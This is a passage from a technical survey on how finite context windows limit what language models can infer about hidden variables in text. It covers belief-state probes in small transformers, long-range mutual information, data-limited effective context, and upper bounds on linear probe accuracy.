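The result holds even for sources whose state never mixes. Sharan and colleagues describe a hidden Markov model that repeats one binary string of length n forever, for which a window of order log n is enough for accurate prediction. Because the result is this general, its rate is slower than α^M. They also prove that no better rate holds in general, because for some models with n states, a window of c × log n / ε tokens, with c a constant below 1, can't bring the average error below ε.

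### A bit stated once and used once

Suppose a story mentions whether its narrator is left-handed or right-handed, each with probability one half, and a single word 1,000 tokens later depends on which. Nothing in between gives a hint. A predictor with the full history gets the later word right, but one whose window is shorter than 1,000 tokens gives each possibility a probability of one half and has a loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats, on that word.

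Averaged over the 1,000 tokens, the loss is only about 0.0007 nats per token. But once the first mention has left the window, the best guess of the narrator's handedness is right only half the time, and no probe of the activation can do better.

This is nearly the worst case that Sharan and colleagues' bound allows. Past and future share at most one bit, so I is 0.693 nats, and the bound for a window of 999 tokens is also about 0.0007. A longer window also need not help gradually. In this example, a window of 900 tokens is no better than one of ten, but one more token at the right point removes the entire loss.

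Filter stability fails for this source. The hidden state has to carry the bit for 1,000 steps, and states that differ in the bit can't lead to the same next state until the story has used it, so δ(T) is zero. Akman and colleagues bound the expected error at every position, including the one where the bit matters, and there the two predictors' probabilities differ by one half. This error barely changes the average over positions, which is why Sharan and colleagues suggest scoring predictors only at selected positions or giving more weight to rarer words. How often real text states something important only once is an empirical question.

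### Belief states in small transformers

For a small hidden Markov model, researchers can calculate the exact belief about the hidden state after every sequence and look for it in a trained network. Shai and colleagues did this with Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) sets Mess3's parameters so that the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05. The token matches the new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens appears with probability 0.075.

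After a long run of A's, the belief in state A levels off at 0.989. If a B follows, the belief becomes 0.57 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.03 for C, because the B may reflect a real change of state or just noise. Each sequence of tokens leads to its own point in a triangle of possible beliefs, and these points form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on such sequences and recorded its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They then fitted a linear regression from the final vector's 64 coordinates to the three probabilities in the exact belief. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02, and the regression's output clearly showed the fractal. The fit improved as the transformer trained, and it held up when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among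 the sequences, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't an artefact of the method.

The regression's target was the belief rather than the state. Even when the activation encodes the belief precisely, the state is not A in 43% of cases after a long run of A's and one B. The beliefs in this experiment also exclude evidence from before the window, since they start from the long-run frequencies of the states at the first token the network sees.

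In the third section, the final activation was a function of the logits alone under the diversity condition. That condition can't hold for Mess3, because a vector with 64 coordinates would require 65 tokens and Mess3 has three. Only two log-ratios determine the output, so the network has plenty of room to also store the belief.

A second source, RRXOR, emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. No single layer held the beliefs, but a regression on all layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R-squared of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later tokens, though not in the final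 layer, which feeds the output.

Optimal prediction doesn't require this encoding to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also didn't test whether the network uses the encoded beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates. The network may not do so, since the transformers in the regression study by Liu and colleagues came close to the Bayes-optimal loss on familiar tasks but didn't always behave like Bayesian predictors when the tasks changed.

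### Why the encoding stays approximate

The exact update is sequential, because each new belief depends on the previous one, but a transformer's attention layers read all the tokens in the window at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) adapted the equations for optimal prediction to this parallel processing. The adapted equations predicted the attention patterns and the geometry of the activations in detail, which suggests that the networks perform a partial, parallel form of Bayesian updating.

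Farrugia-Roberts examined whether longer training closes the gap. In 16 transformers trained on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as many as in the original experiment, the excess prediction loss and the probe's error both fell roughly as power laws. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the probe's error stopped falling, rose, and then began to level off.

Farrugia-Roberts's explanation is that a finite network can't represent the exact posterior. Its activations may converge to the nearest approximation it can represent, passing close to the exact beliefs on the way and then moving slightly away from them. A simple mathematical model of this process produces the same dip and plateau, but it doesn't fit the measured curves quantitatively, and the evidence comes from a single run. If the explanation is right, a probe's remaining error on a fully trained network can come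 from the architecture rather than from too little training or too little evidence in the text.

### Several hidden states at once

Text has many latents, and representing a joint belief about all of them takes many dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small processes side by side, three of them copies of Mess3, and merged their outputs into a single token, giving a vocabulary of 432 tokens plus a start marker. The belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so five separate beliefs need ten dimensions in total, while a joint belief over all five needs 242.

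If the processes are independent given the tokens, the joint posterior is the product of the posteriors for each process, so storing those separately loses no information. The trained networks stored them separately. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variance in their activations, and the parts for different processes were nearly orthogonal. The result was similar in networks with 480 coordinates, although these had enough room for the joint belief.

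Liu, Gong and colleagues relied on the context making the latents nearly certain to get such a split. Here the split comes from the processes' independence, and the networks gave each process its own subspace even when its state was uncertain. However, the experiments can't show that the networks stored more than they needed to predict the next token, because the belief about each process's state corresponds one-to-one to that process's next-token probabilities.

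The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the beliefs, because a token that fits one process well is more likely to be genuine, and a genuine token is also better evidence about the other processes. Separate beliefs can't represent this link, but the networks still settled on them within a few hundred training steps, using about ten dimensions. When the noise was strong, the networks later expanded into more dimensions to recover the lost accuracy. With little noise, they kept the separate beliefs throughout training. When the text leaves latents both uncertain and correlated, a network may therefore encode each one's probabilities well but lose part of the correlation.

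### A hidden state in natural-looking text

These sources do not resemble language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a known hidden state to ordinary prose. Gemma-2-2B, a language model, wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction was the hidden state. At each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

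Jerpelea could calculate the exact posterior, because each token depended only on the visible text and the current direction. A linear regression from the new model's best layer to this posterior reached an R-squared of 0.49. Another model, trained on text in which the state jumped to any of the other seven values at random, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the direction in recent words rather than from using the order of the ring. The difference between the two models disappeared on tokens before the first change of state, where the order does not help.

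To guess the state itself, Jerpelea picked the direction with the highest regression output. This was right for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Even an ideal observer, who knew the exact token probabilities for every direction, was right for only 76.2%. Of the probe's 42.3-point shortfall from a perfect score, 23.8 points are therefore due to the text and 18.5 to the model and the probe. The text's share is plausible because each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence and the state changed after about 20 tokens on average. One stay in a state therefore supplied one to two nats, while identifying one of eight equally likely states takes about two.

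## How much evidence natural text keeps at long range

Researchers can't calculate how much information a finite window loses about the latents behind an ordinary book, because nobody knows all of those latents, but they can measure how much earlier text helps to predict later text. If two parts of a text are independent given the latents Z, the information they share can't exceed the information that the first part holds about Z. A large amount of shared information therefore means that distant text holds evidence about something that still affects the later text, though researchers can't tell from the measurement what that is.

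### Information shared by two parts of a text

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, cut blocks of L tokens into two parts and estimated the mutual information between them, which they call bipartite mutual information. Texts of a thousand tokens never repeat often enough to count, so they used the probabilities q of a large language model:

estimate = average of [log q(second part | first part) − log q(second part)]

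This is the model's loss on the second part read alone, minus its loss on the same part read after the first. The estimate is exact if q matches the true probabilities. The second part often begins mid-sentence, and language models assign low probability to such openings, so Chen and colleagues used frequency counts to correct the estimate for the first two tokens. They also used a second estimator that compares genuine pairs of parts with shuffled ones.

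Measured with Llama 3.1 405B, the information shared between parts of a text grew with its length L as a power law, L^κ, over thousands of tokens in books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia. For splits into unequal parts, the fitted exponent κ ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. Hilberg, who first proposed such a law in 1990, found an exponent of about 0.5 using texts of up to 100 characters. A later study using compression programs found 0.95 for millions of tokens, which Chen and colleagues consider an overestimate.

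The estimated exponents are probably too low, because using a long first part well is harder than predicting the second part alone. At long lengths, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3 gave lower estimates than Llama 3.1 405B. The estimates thus depend on how much information a particular model can extract from the first part, and a better model might extract more.

Mutual information between two single tokens is a poor substitute for this measure. Suppose a source picks one random token and repeats it forever. Any two tokens then share all their information, however far apart they are, but two long halves of the text share no more information than two neighbouring tokens do.

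### Bounds that assume a finite total

The two halves of a document from the two-topic source share at most one bit of information, however long they are, because only the topic connects them. For a hidden Markov model with n states, the limit is log n. With a fixed latent that has k continuous parameters, such as the proportions of k + 1 topics, the shared information typically grows as about (k/2) × log L. Power-law growth eventually exceeds all of these, so if natural text follows a power law at every length, no fixed, finite set of such latents can explain it, and longer texts must keep adding new ones, such as characters and events.

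One of the fits, 2.01 × L^0.79, gives about 470 nats of mutual information for a block of 1,000 tokens. A hidden Markov model would need more than 10^200 states for its past and future to share that much information.

Sharan and colleagues bound the average excess loss of a predictor with a window of ℓ tokens by I/ℓ, where I is the mutual information between the past and the entire future. This bound gives no guarantee if I is infinite, but the proof still works if I is replaced with the information between the past and the next ℓ tokens. If that information grows as ℓ^κ, the bound becomes proportional to ℓ^(κ − 1). With κ = 0.8, a window ten times as long lowers the bound by 37%, compared with 90% when I is finite.

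Measurements of the loss itself allow a check on κ. Write h(n) for the lowest achievable loss with n preceding tokens, and suppose that it approaches its limit as n^(−γ). The information shared by two halves of length ℓ is

[h(0) + … + h(ℓ − 1)] − [h(ℓ) + … + h(2ℓ − 1)]

which grows as ℓ^(1 − γ), so κ should equal 1 − γ. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, trained models on growing amounts of text until the loss at short context lengths stopped changing, and took γ from the resulting curve. They found 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Transformers and other kinds of model agreed on the curve.

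Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how much each additional token of context lowers perplexity (the exponential of the loss), then subtracted the reduction from the same context with its words scrambled. Across ten corpora from six language families, this difference fell roughly as 1/d for distances d from 10 to about 1,000 tokens, so the tokens 100 to 1,000 back contribute about as much in total as those 10 to 100 back. When measured in log-probability instead of perplexity, the difference fell with an average exponent of 1.18. If h(n) falls as n^(−γ), the gain per token falls as n^(−γ − 1), so an exponent of 1.18 corresponds to a γ of 0.18.

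| Measurement | Range in tokens | γ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information (Chen and colleagues) | up to thousands | 0.17 to 0.4 |
| Loss by context length (Cagnetta and colleagues) | up to a few tens | 0.265 and 0.325 |
| Benefit of word order (Barenholtz) | 10 to about 1,000 | 0.18 |

The three results agree, which is encouraging, but they don't measure the same quantity. Scrambling makes no difference in the two-topic source because only word counts matter there, so Barenholtz's method would find no long-range influence. In natural text, scrambled context at long range helped the language models very little. Perhaps the nearer words had already made the topic clear, or the models couldn't use scrambled text because it was unlike their training data.

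If the power law continued far beyond the measured range, a window of a million tokens would still have between 6% and 30% of the excess loss of a window of 1,000. Truncation would then matter at any practical window length for texts longer than the window. But excess loss is an average over all predictions, so we can't infer from it how much of the lost information concerns any particular latent.

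### The size of the stored history

A predictor can use earlier text only if it has stored information about that text. Chen and colleagues define the history state as the smallest set of stored variables that, together with the current token, determines the model's predictions. In a transformer, the history state is the keys and values, which are vectors stored for each earlier token and used by attention. In a recurrent network or a state space model such as Mamba, it is a hidden state of fixed size.

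Everything that the first half contributes to the predictions must pass through the history state or the latest token. A variable can't transmit more information than its own entropy, which gives the bound

captured information ≤ C × (number of coordinates in the history state) + log M

where M is the vocabulary size and C is the information that one coordinate can hold. To keep up with natural text, the history state must therefore grow at least as fast as L^κ. A transformer's keys and values grow in proportion to L, which is fast enough. A fixed hidden state eventually falls behind, and so does a transformer that discards everything outside a fixed window.

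In tests on books with sequences of 4,096 tokens, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model did about equally well early in the sequence, but the transformer did better later. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their condition, but the bound is very loose at such lengths. By the fit above, 4,096 tokens correspond to about 2,100 bits, which about 130 16-bit numbers could hold, and a Mamba model stores far more numbers than that. The gap more likely comes from how well the trained network uses its state than from a lack of capacity.

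### A second window, set by the training data

A network can have a long window and still not have learned to use the distant tokens in it. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, explained how limited training data can cause this. They used the random hierarchy model, which generates each sentence from a tree of latents. It draws a symbol for the root and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on down to the tokens. Every symbol has m equally likely replacement rules, drawn at random once and then fixed. No pair can come from two different symbols, so a complete sentence determines all of its latents.

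In one experiment, sentences have eight tokens, every level has its own vocabulary of v = 32 symbols, and each symbol has m = 8 rules. The network must predict the last token from the other seven.

1. Two tokens are correlated only through the latents that connect them. The last token is most strongly correlated with its neighbour, which has the same parent. It is less correlated with the two tokens before that, which share only a grandparent, and least with the first four. Each further level divides the typical correlation by m.

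2. A correlation measured on P sentences includes sampling noise proportional to 1/√P, so correlations smaller than the noise are undetectable.

3. Comparing the two gives the number of sentences that it takes to detect a correlation through a common ancestor ℓ levels up: v × m^(2ℓ − 1) / (1 − m/v). Each further level needs m² = 64 times as many sentences and about doubles the distance.

4. A training set of P sentences therefore reveals correlations only up to some distance t*(P). Cagnetta and Wyart call this the effective context window.

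Within that distance, correlations are enough to find the latents. If two different pairs of tokens have the same correlations with the last token, a learner can treat them as products of the same parent symbol, then repeat the procedure one level up. This takes far fewer examples than memorising whole contexts. With 16-token sentences, a learner would need about 90 million examples to detect the deepest correlations, while the grammar allows about 10^15 different sentences.

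Their formulas also bound the lowest achievable loss for each window. Without any context, it is log 32, or 3.47 nats.

| Tokens in the window | Sentences needed to use them all | Lowest achievable loss is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | 2.17 nats |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 1.13 nats |
| 7 | about 1.4 million | 0.54 nats |

The transformers' loss fell in steps, at roughly these numbers of sentences. When Cagnetta and Wyart shortened the window, the loss followed the same curve for the first steps, then flattened at a level that depended on the window's length. With a window of three tokens and about 22,000 sentences, increasing only the window or only the number of sentences brings little improvement.

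Convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens layer by layer, came to represent the latents at the same data thresholds. Cagnetta and Wyart tested this by either replacing a latent symbol in a sentence or keeping the symbol and changing the rule used to expand it. Once there was enough data for a given level, the deeper layers responded to a new symbol but hardly to a new rule, so they encoded the latent rather than the particular tokens beneath it.

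In Shakespeare's plays, correlations between characters of text fell with distance t as about t^(−1.4). The effective context window should therefore grow with the amount of training data P as P^(1/2.8), so doubling the window should take about seven times as much data. Transformers trained to predict single characters in the plays had learning curves that flattened at different amounts of data for different window lengths. The curves coincided after rescaling with this exponent. A test on Wikipedia gave the same result.

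The argument doesn't prove that a network needs detectable correlations at a given distance. The effective window depends on the type of network as well as the text and the amount of data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) found that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers on the same kind of data. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, just as the grammar applies the same rules, which gives the network access to stronger correlations.

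### From correlations to the loss curve

The 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues uses this reasoning to predict how fast the loss of a language model falls with more data. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β), and the noise falls as P^(−1/2), where P now counts training tokens. Setting the two equal gives a horizon proportional to P^(1/(2β)). The loss above its floor is proportional to n^(−γ) at horizon n, so it should fall as

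P^(−γ / (2β))

Both exponents come from measurements on the text, which leaves nothing to adjust:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of the loss with context length, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Decay of correlations with distance, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent of the loss curve | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Growth of the horizon with ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |

The measured learning curves were consistent with both predictions over most of the range tested. The curves for different context lengths also nearly overlapped after rescaling by the two exponents.

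The prediction assumes that a network quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon, so that the horizon limits the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and the loss at these lengths approached its final value faster than the overall loss curve fell.

The largest horizon in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. If the same exponents held further out, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take between one million and five million times as much data. That extrapolation is doubtful, because correlations in WikiText already follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory applies to models with very large training sets and windows. Measurements by Chen and colleagues and by Barenholtz show that large pretrained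 models do benefit from much more distant text. These models may also learn a general pattern from nearby text, such as that names tend to recur, and apply it at distances where few individual correlations would be detectable.

A latent can seem to be missing from a network's activations because the network had too little training data, even when the evidence for the latent is in the window. The network may in effect compute a posterior from only the last few hundred tokens of a window that holds many thousands.

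### Training documents cut into chunks

Networks are rarely trained on whole documents. Cagnetta and colleagues describe the common procedure, which joins all the documents into one long sequence and takes stretches of fixed length from it. Most stretches that contain later parts of a long document therefore omit its beginning, and a short document shares its stretch with unrelated ones.

Cutting long documents into chunks reduces the evidence for long-range dependence even at distances that fit inside the window. A chunk of T tokens contains only T − n pairs of tokens that are n positions apart. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, about 98% of pairs 100 positions apart stay together, but only about 2% of pairs 4,000 positions apart do. By the argument about sampling noise, a network then needs over forty times as much text to detect a correlation at 4,000 tokens as it would if the documents were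 whole.

Joining documents turns a fixed latent variable into one that changes. If documents from the two-topic source follow one another without a marker, the best predictor for the joined text must allow for a new topic at every word and give less weight to old evidence. This makes it less accurate on a single long document. A marker between documents lets the predictor discard the old evidence when a new document begins, but only if it learns to do so.

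Developers can also block attention between documents that share a stretch of training text. According to Chen and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 models were trained with such a mask and DeepSeek V3 was not. They suggest this difference as one reason DeepSeek V3 gave lower estimates of long-range information. The comparison is weak evidence, since the models differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues offer a second explanation, that DeepSeek V3 sends each token through only some of its specialised subnetworks and may need information about the topic to choose them well.

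### How long a latent stays in the activations

Once a network has inferred a latent, it may keep encoding it for as long as the latent affects the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, examined this by measuring the autocorrelation of activations. They subtracted the average activation at each position, rescaled the resulting vectors, and averaged the inner products between pairs of positions a given distance apart. A latent that both vectors encode in the same direction raises the autocorrelation.

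They trained a five-layer transformer on 32-token sentences from the random hierarchy model until its loss was nearly optimal. Each sentence has a tree of 32 tokens and 31 latents. For every layer and position, they fitted the activation vector as a sum of contributions from all 63 nodes.

This regression predicts the activation from all the nodes jointly, whereas a linear probe predicts a node from the activation. Because the nodes are correlated, a probe for a parent symbol scores above zero wherever the activation encodes one of its children. The parent's score in the joint regression includes only the variance that the other nodes don't explain. A probe can also predict a latent perfectly even if the latent accounts for less than 10% of the activation's variance.

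In the first layer, activations mostly encoded the token just read at odd positions and the parent of the pair just completed at even positions. Deeper layers encoded latents further up the tree and continued to encode them for longer. For example, one latent generates tokens 17 to 24. In the third layer, it explained 90% of the variance at position 24 and 79% at position 25, and its share then faded to 2.6% by position 31, near the end of the text its parent generates.

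Three such latents should dominate the autocorrelation in the fourth layer, measured from position 31. Their predicted contributions accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured value, depending on the distance. Most of the rest appeared only at the shortest distances and came from parts of the activation that no sum over single nodes can describe. The steps in the autocorrelation appeared one at a time during training, each when the network had learned the corresponding level of the tree.

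In the last layer, by contrast, the three latents explained only 2.2%, 0.5% and 0.2% of the variance at position 31, while the token about to be predicted explained 31%. This fits the earlier evidence that the final activation holds information for predicting the next token, while intermediate layers hold more of the information needed to predict later tokens. All these results come from one grammar and one training run.

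The latents of natural text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. They defined a feature's persistence as the number of consecutive tokens on which it stays active. In five language models, including Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, median persistence generally rose with depth, then levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. The rise largely disappeared when they shuffled the token positions, so how often features are active doesn't fully explain it.

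They then removed features from the activations of a deep layer and recalculated the autocorrelation during the longest stretches of activity:

| Removed from Gemma 2 | Change in autocorrelation |
|---|---|
| One persistent feature | −3.0% to −3.9% |
| Three persistent features | −4.6% to −7.5% |
| All active features | −53% to −68% |
| One active but non-persistent feature | about 0% |

No single feature accounts for much of the autocorrelation, and a substantial part remains even after all of them are removed. Removing a direction that two vectors share lowers their inner product almost by definition, and the calculation changes only the recorded vectors, so it doesn't test whether Gemma 2 uses these features for prediction.

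A feature can stay active through a long text even if the network does not retain old evidence. In an article about football, nearly every sentence gives new evidence of the topic, so a network with a short effective window could keep a football feature active throughout. A feature that stays active after its only evidence has moved far back in the window would be a stronger sign that the network retains old evidence.

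## The highest accuracy a linear probe can reach

A linear probe can't identify a latent variable more reliably than someone who knows the variable's exact posterior given the tokens in the window, because the probe reads only activations, which the network computes from those tokens. This limits every probe's accuracy on fresh texts, sometimes so severely that a network with a perfect representation of the variable appears to have failed to represent it.

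The data-processing inequality states that processing can lose information about a variable but can't add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies it to probes. The inequality also covers long chains of reasoning. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026), which concerns the diagnosis of pupils' mistakes, includes a corollary that reasoning generated from a pupil's answer alone carries no information about the cause of the mistake beyond what the answer contains.

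### Three scores and their limits

For a single context, guessing the value c is right with probability p(c | context), so the best guess is the value with the largest posterior probability. Averaging over contexts gives the first limit:

accuracy ≤ average of the largest posterior probability

Xu and Yu give the example of a pupil who writes that (−2)² is −4. The pupil may have squared 2 and then attached the minus sign, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. If these are the only possible causes and they are equally likely, someone who sees only this answer can identify the cause correctly at most half the time.

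Many probes output probabilities, and their log loss splits in the same way as the cross-entropy loss of a next-token predictor:

log loss = H(Z | context) + average KL(posterior ‖ probe's probabilities)

The log loss is therefore at least H(Z | context).

For a numerical latent, researchers usually report R-squared, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the latent. The error also has two parts:

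mean squared error = average posterior variance + average of (posterior mean − probe's output)²

A perfect probe removes only the second part. The variance of Z is the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior mean, so

R-squared ≤ Var(E[Z | context]) / Var(Z)

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses this ratio as the ceiling for probes.

In the two-topic source, a five-word text can be split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0 between a and b:

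| Split | Share of texts | Posterior of the likelier topic |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 57.6% | 0.600 |
| 4–1 | 33.6% | 0.771 |
| 5–0 | 8.8% | 0.884 |

The accuracy ceiling is the average of the last column weighted by the shares, which is 0.683. For the R-squared ceiling, we code topic 1 as 1 and topic 2 as 0, which gives the latent a variance of 0.25. The posterior mean is then the probability of topic 1, and its average squared distance from one half is 0.043. The R-squared ceiling is therefore 0.043/0.25, or about 0.17. A network that represents the posterior perfectly gets an accuracy of 68% and an R-squared of 0.17.

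Sometimes one knows only the conditional entropy. Fano's inequality then limits the error rate e of any guess among s possible values:

H(Z | context) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(s − 1)

H₂(e) is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability e. For two topics, the last term is zero. Five words leave 0.87 bits of uncertainty, so the error rate is at least 0.29 and accuracy is at most 71%. The exact maximum is 68.3%, slightly below this bound. With 20 possible topics and two bits of uncertainty, at least 27% of guesses must be wrong.

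### When one value is much commoner

A probe that always predicts the most common value is right as often as that value occurs. A probe can therefore have high accuracy without using any information from the context.

If 90% of documents in the two-topic source are about topic 1, the probability of topic 1 is still 54% after five b's in a row. The best guess is therefore topic 1 for every five-word text. This gives an accuracy ceiling of 90%, which a probe that ignores the activation also reaches, so a perfect representation and an empty one give the same accuracy. R-squared still differs between them, although its ceiling is only 0.08. The accuracy ceiling returns to 68.3% if the test set has equal numbers of texts from each topic, so a ceiling depends on the mix of labels as well as on the window.

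### Four parts of a shortfall

In Jerpelea's experiment with a planted hidden state, the text accounted for 23.8 points of the probe's shortfall, and the model and the probe together for the other 18.5. One can split the second figure further. Let the best accuracy from the activation be what a reader would achieve who knew the exact posterior given the activation vector. The distance between 100% and a measured score is then the sum of four parts:

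1. Doubt left by the context: 100% minus the best accuracy from the context.
2. Information that the network dropped: the best accuracy from the context minus the best accuracy from the activation.
3. Information that is present but not linear: the best accuracy from the activation minus that of the best linear probe.
4. Probe training error: the accuracy of the best linear probe minus the measured accuracy.

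*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) similarly splits the excess error of probes on learned representations into four parts, which come from a limited class of functions, finite pretraining data, imperfect representation learning and finite data for the probe. The split depends on the order in which these sources are introduced, as it does for the list above.

The third part depends on the kind of probe. Suppose a network encodes the log-odds of topic 1 linearly. After five words, a linear regression on the log-odds has an R-squared of 0.172, just below the ceiling of 0.174. After 101 words, the ceiling is about 0.94 but the regression reaches only 0.81, because the log-odds keep growing while the posterior levels off at 1. A logistic probe, which passes the weighted sum through a softmax, would reach the ceiling in both cases.

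Fitting a probe to a limited number of texts can add a large error. For example, an ordinary least-squares regression might predict the true topic from an activation vector with 4,096 coordinates, one of which equals the posterior after five words. If the coordinates are normally distributed and the regression is trained on 10,000 texts, the standard formula implies that it leaves about 1.7 times as much variance unexplained on new texts as the best linear probe would. Its expected R-squared on new texts is then about −0.4, which is worse than always predicting one half. With 100,000 training texts it is about 0.14. Penalising large weights reduces the added error, and plotting the score against the number of training texts shows how much remains.

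Accuracy can also stay the same when a network discards information. If a network kept only which of the two words was more common, the highest accuracy a probe could reach from its activation would still be 68.3%, but the highest possible R-squared would fall from 0.174 to 0.133, because the probe could not distinguish a 3–2 split from a 5–0 split.

### Information that is there but hard to extract

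Strictly speaking, the second part may always be zero. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vector, so the vector identifies the sentence and contains all the information the sentence gives about any variable. Earlier, two contexts shared one final activation because a perfect predictor had to give them identical logits. A trained network would give them slightly different logits, and a probe of unlimited complexity could use that difference to tell the contexts apart.

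Mutual information is a poor measure of what a network represents because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text does. In practice, whether researchers can tell dropped information from information encoded non-linearly depends on which probes they can train.

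In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) make this dependence explicit by imagining an agent that starts with a prior over probes, sees N labelled examples and then predicts labels. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in the agent's log loss from also seeing the representation. Under a weak condition on the agent's beliefs, it can't exceed the true mutual information. As N grows, it converges to the true value if the agent's family of probes contains the correct one, and otherwise to the most information that family can extract.

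Unlike ordinary mutual information, this quantity can increase with processing and can be negative. In one example, two independent variables each take two equally likely values, but the agent's prior gives a match between them a probability of two thirds. Seeing one variable therefore raises the agent's loss in predicting the other from 1 bit to 1.085 bits. Real word representations can also make predictions worse. When the agent had very few examples for labelling parts of speech or grammatical relations, it predicted worse with the high-dimensional vectors of the language model BERT than with a simple table of frequencies. With plentiful English data, a related model, ALBERT, gave better predictions. A probe score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of training examples.

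### Using the posterior as the target

If the exact posterior is known, one can train the probe to output it instead of the true value. The doubt left by the context then no longer counts against the probe, and a perfect score is possible. The formula for the squared error links the two scores on a large test set:

R-squared for the true value = ceiling × R-squared for the posterior mean

A five-word probe with an R-squared of 0.15 for the true topic therefore has an R-squared of about 0.86 for the posterior. The posterior is also a less noisy target. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, 10,000 texts would be enough to fit the posterior exactly.

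*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) uses a linear and a non-linear version of such a probe, each trained to minimise the divergence from the true posterior. It also trains a third probe to reconstruct the network's inputs, which helps check whether an activation merely stores them. Because the posterior is a function of the inputs, a flexible probe could compute it from stored inputs, and the probe's success would then be little evidence that the network had computed the posterior.

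Garg shows what can go wrong without a ceiling. Transformers learned to combine the results of simulated studies, each of which reported an estimate and its sampling variance. The true effect also varied from study to study by an unknown amount, which a model had to infer from the scatter of the estimates. Garg probed the largest model for this hidden variance and computed exact ceilings by numerical integration:

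| Test data | Probe's R-squared | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 84% |
| Dominated by sampling noise | 0.34 | 0.40 | 85% |

The probe's score nearly halved on unfamiliar data, but the ceiling fell by almost the same proportion because noisier studies contain less information about the hidden variance. By the formula above, the share of the ceiling that the probe reached is its R-squared for the posterior mean. This share stayed almost the same, so the lower score isn't evidence that the representation breaks down there.

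### Linear and non-linear probes

Comparing a linear probe with a non-linear one on the same activations gives an estimate of the third part. If the non-linear probe is much more accurate, the activations contain information that the linear probe can't extract. If it is no more accurate, either there is little more information to extract or the non-linear probe was too weak or badly trained to extract it.

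A probe can seem to benefit from extra inputs that add no information about the labels, so differences between probes can be misleading. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers with internal routing signals, such as the gates that choose which subnetwork processes an input. Other researchers had found that probes predict a classifier's mistakes better from its confidence plus these signals than from its confidence alone. Liang and colleagues kept the real signals but redrew the "correct" and "incorrect" labels from a formula that used only the confidence, so the signals held no information about the labels beyond the confidence. Small neural-network probes still showed a gain from the signals in 308 of 600 evaluations, while linear probes never did.

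The false gains came from how the software chose among versions of the probe saved during training. It kept the version with the best accuracy on validation data, although the comparison used log loss and another score for predicted probabilities. The accuracy of the probe given only the confidence stopped improving at epoch 18 on average, when its probabilities were still poor. Choosing by log loss selected epoch 56 on average. On identical training runs, this change reduced false gains from 50 in 120 to none. Replacing the routing signals with random noise produced the same false gains, so the signals did not cause them.

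The repaired comparison had the opposite weakness of missing real signals. Liang and colleagues planted one worth about 0.005 nats, and the comparison did not detect it in any of 20 trials in either of two settings. A different test detected it in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. That test compares the observed gain with the gains obtained after reassigning routing signals among images with similar outputs.

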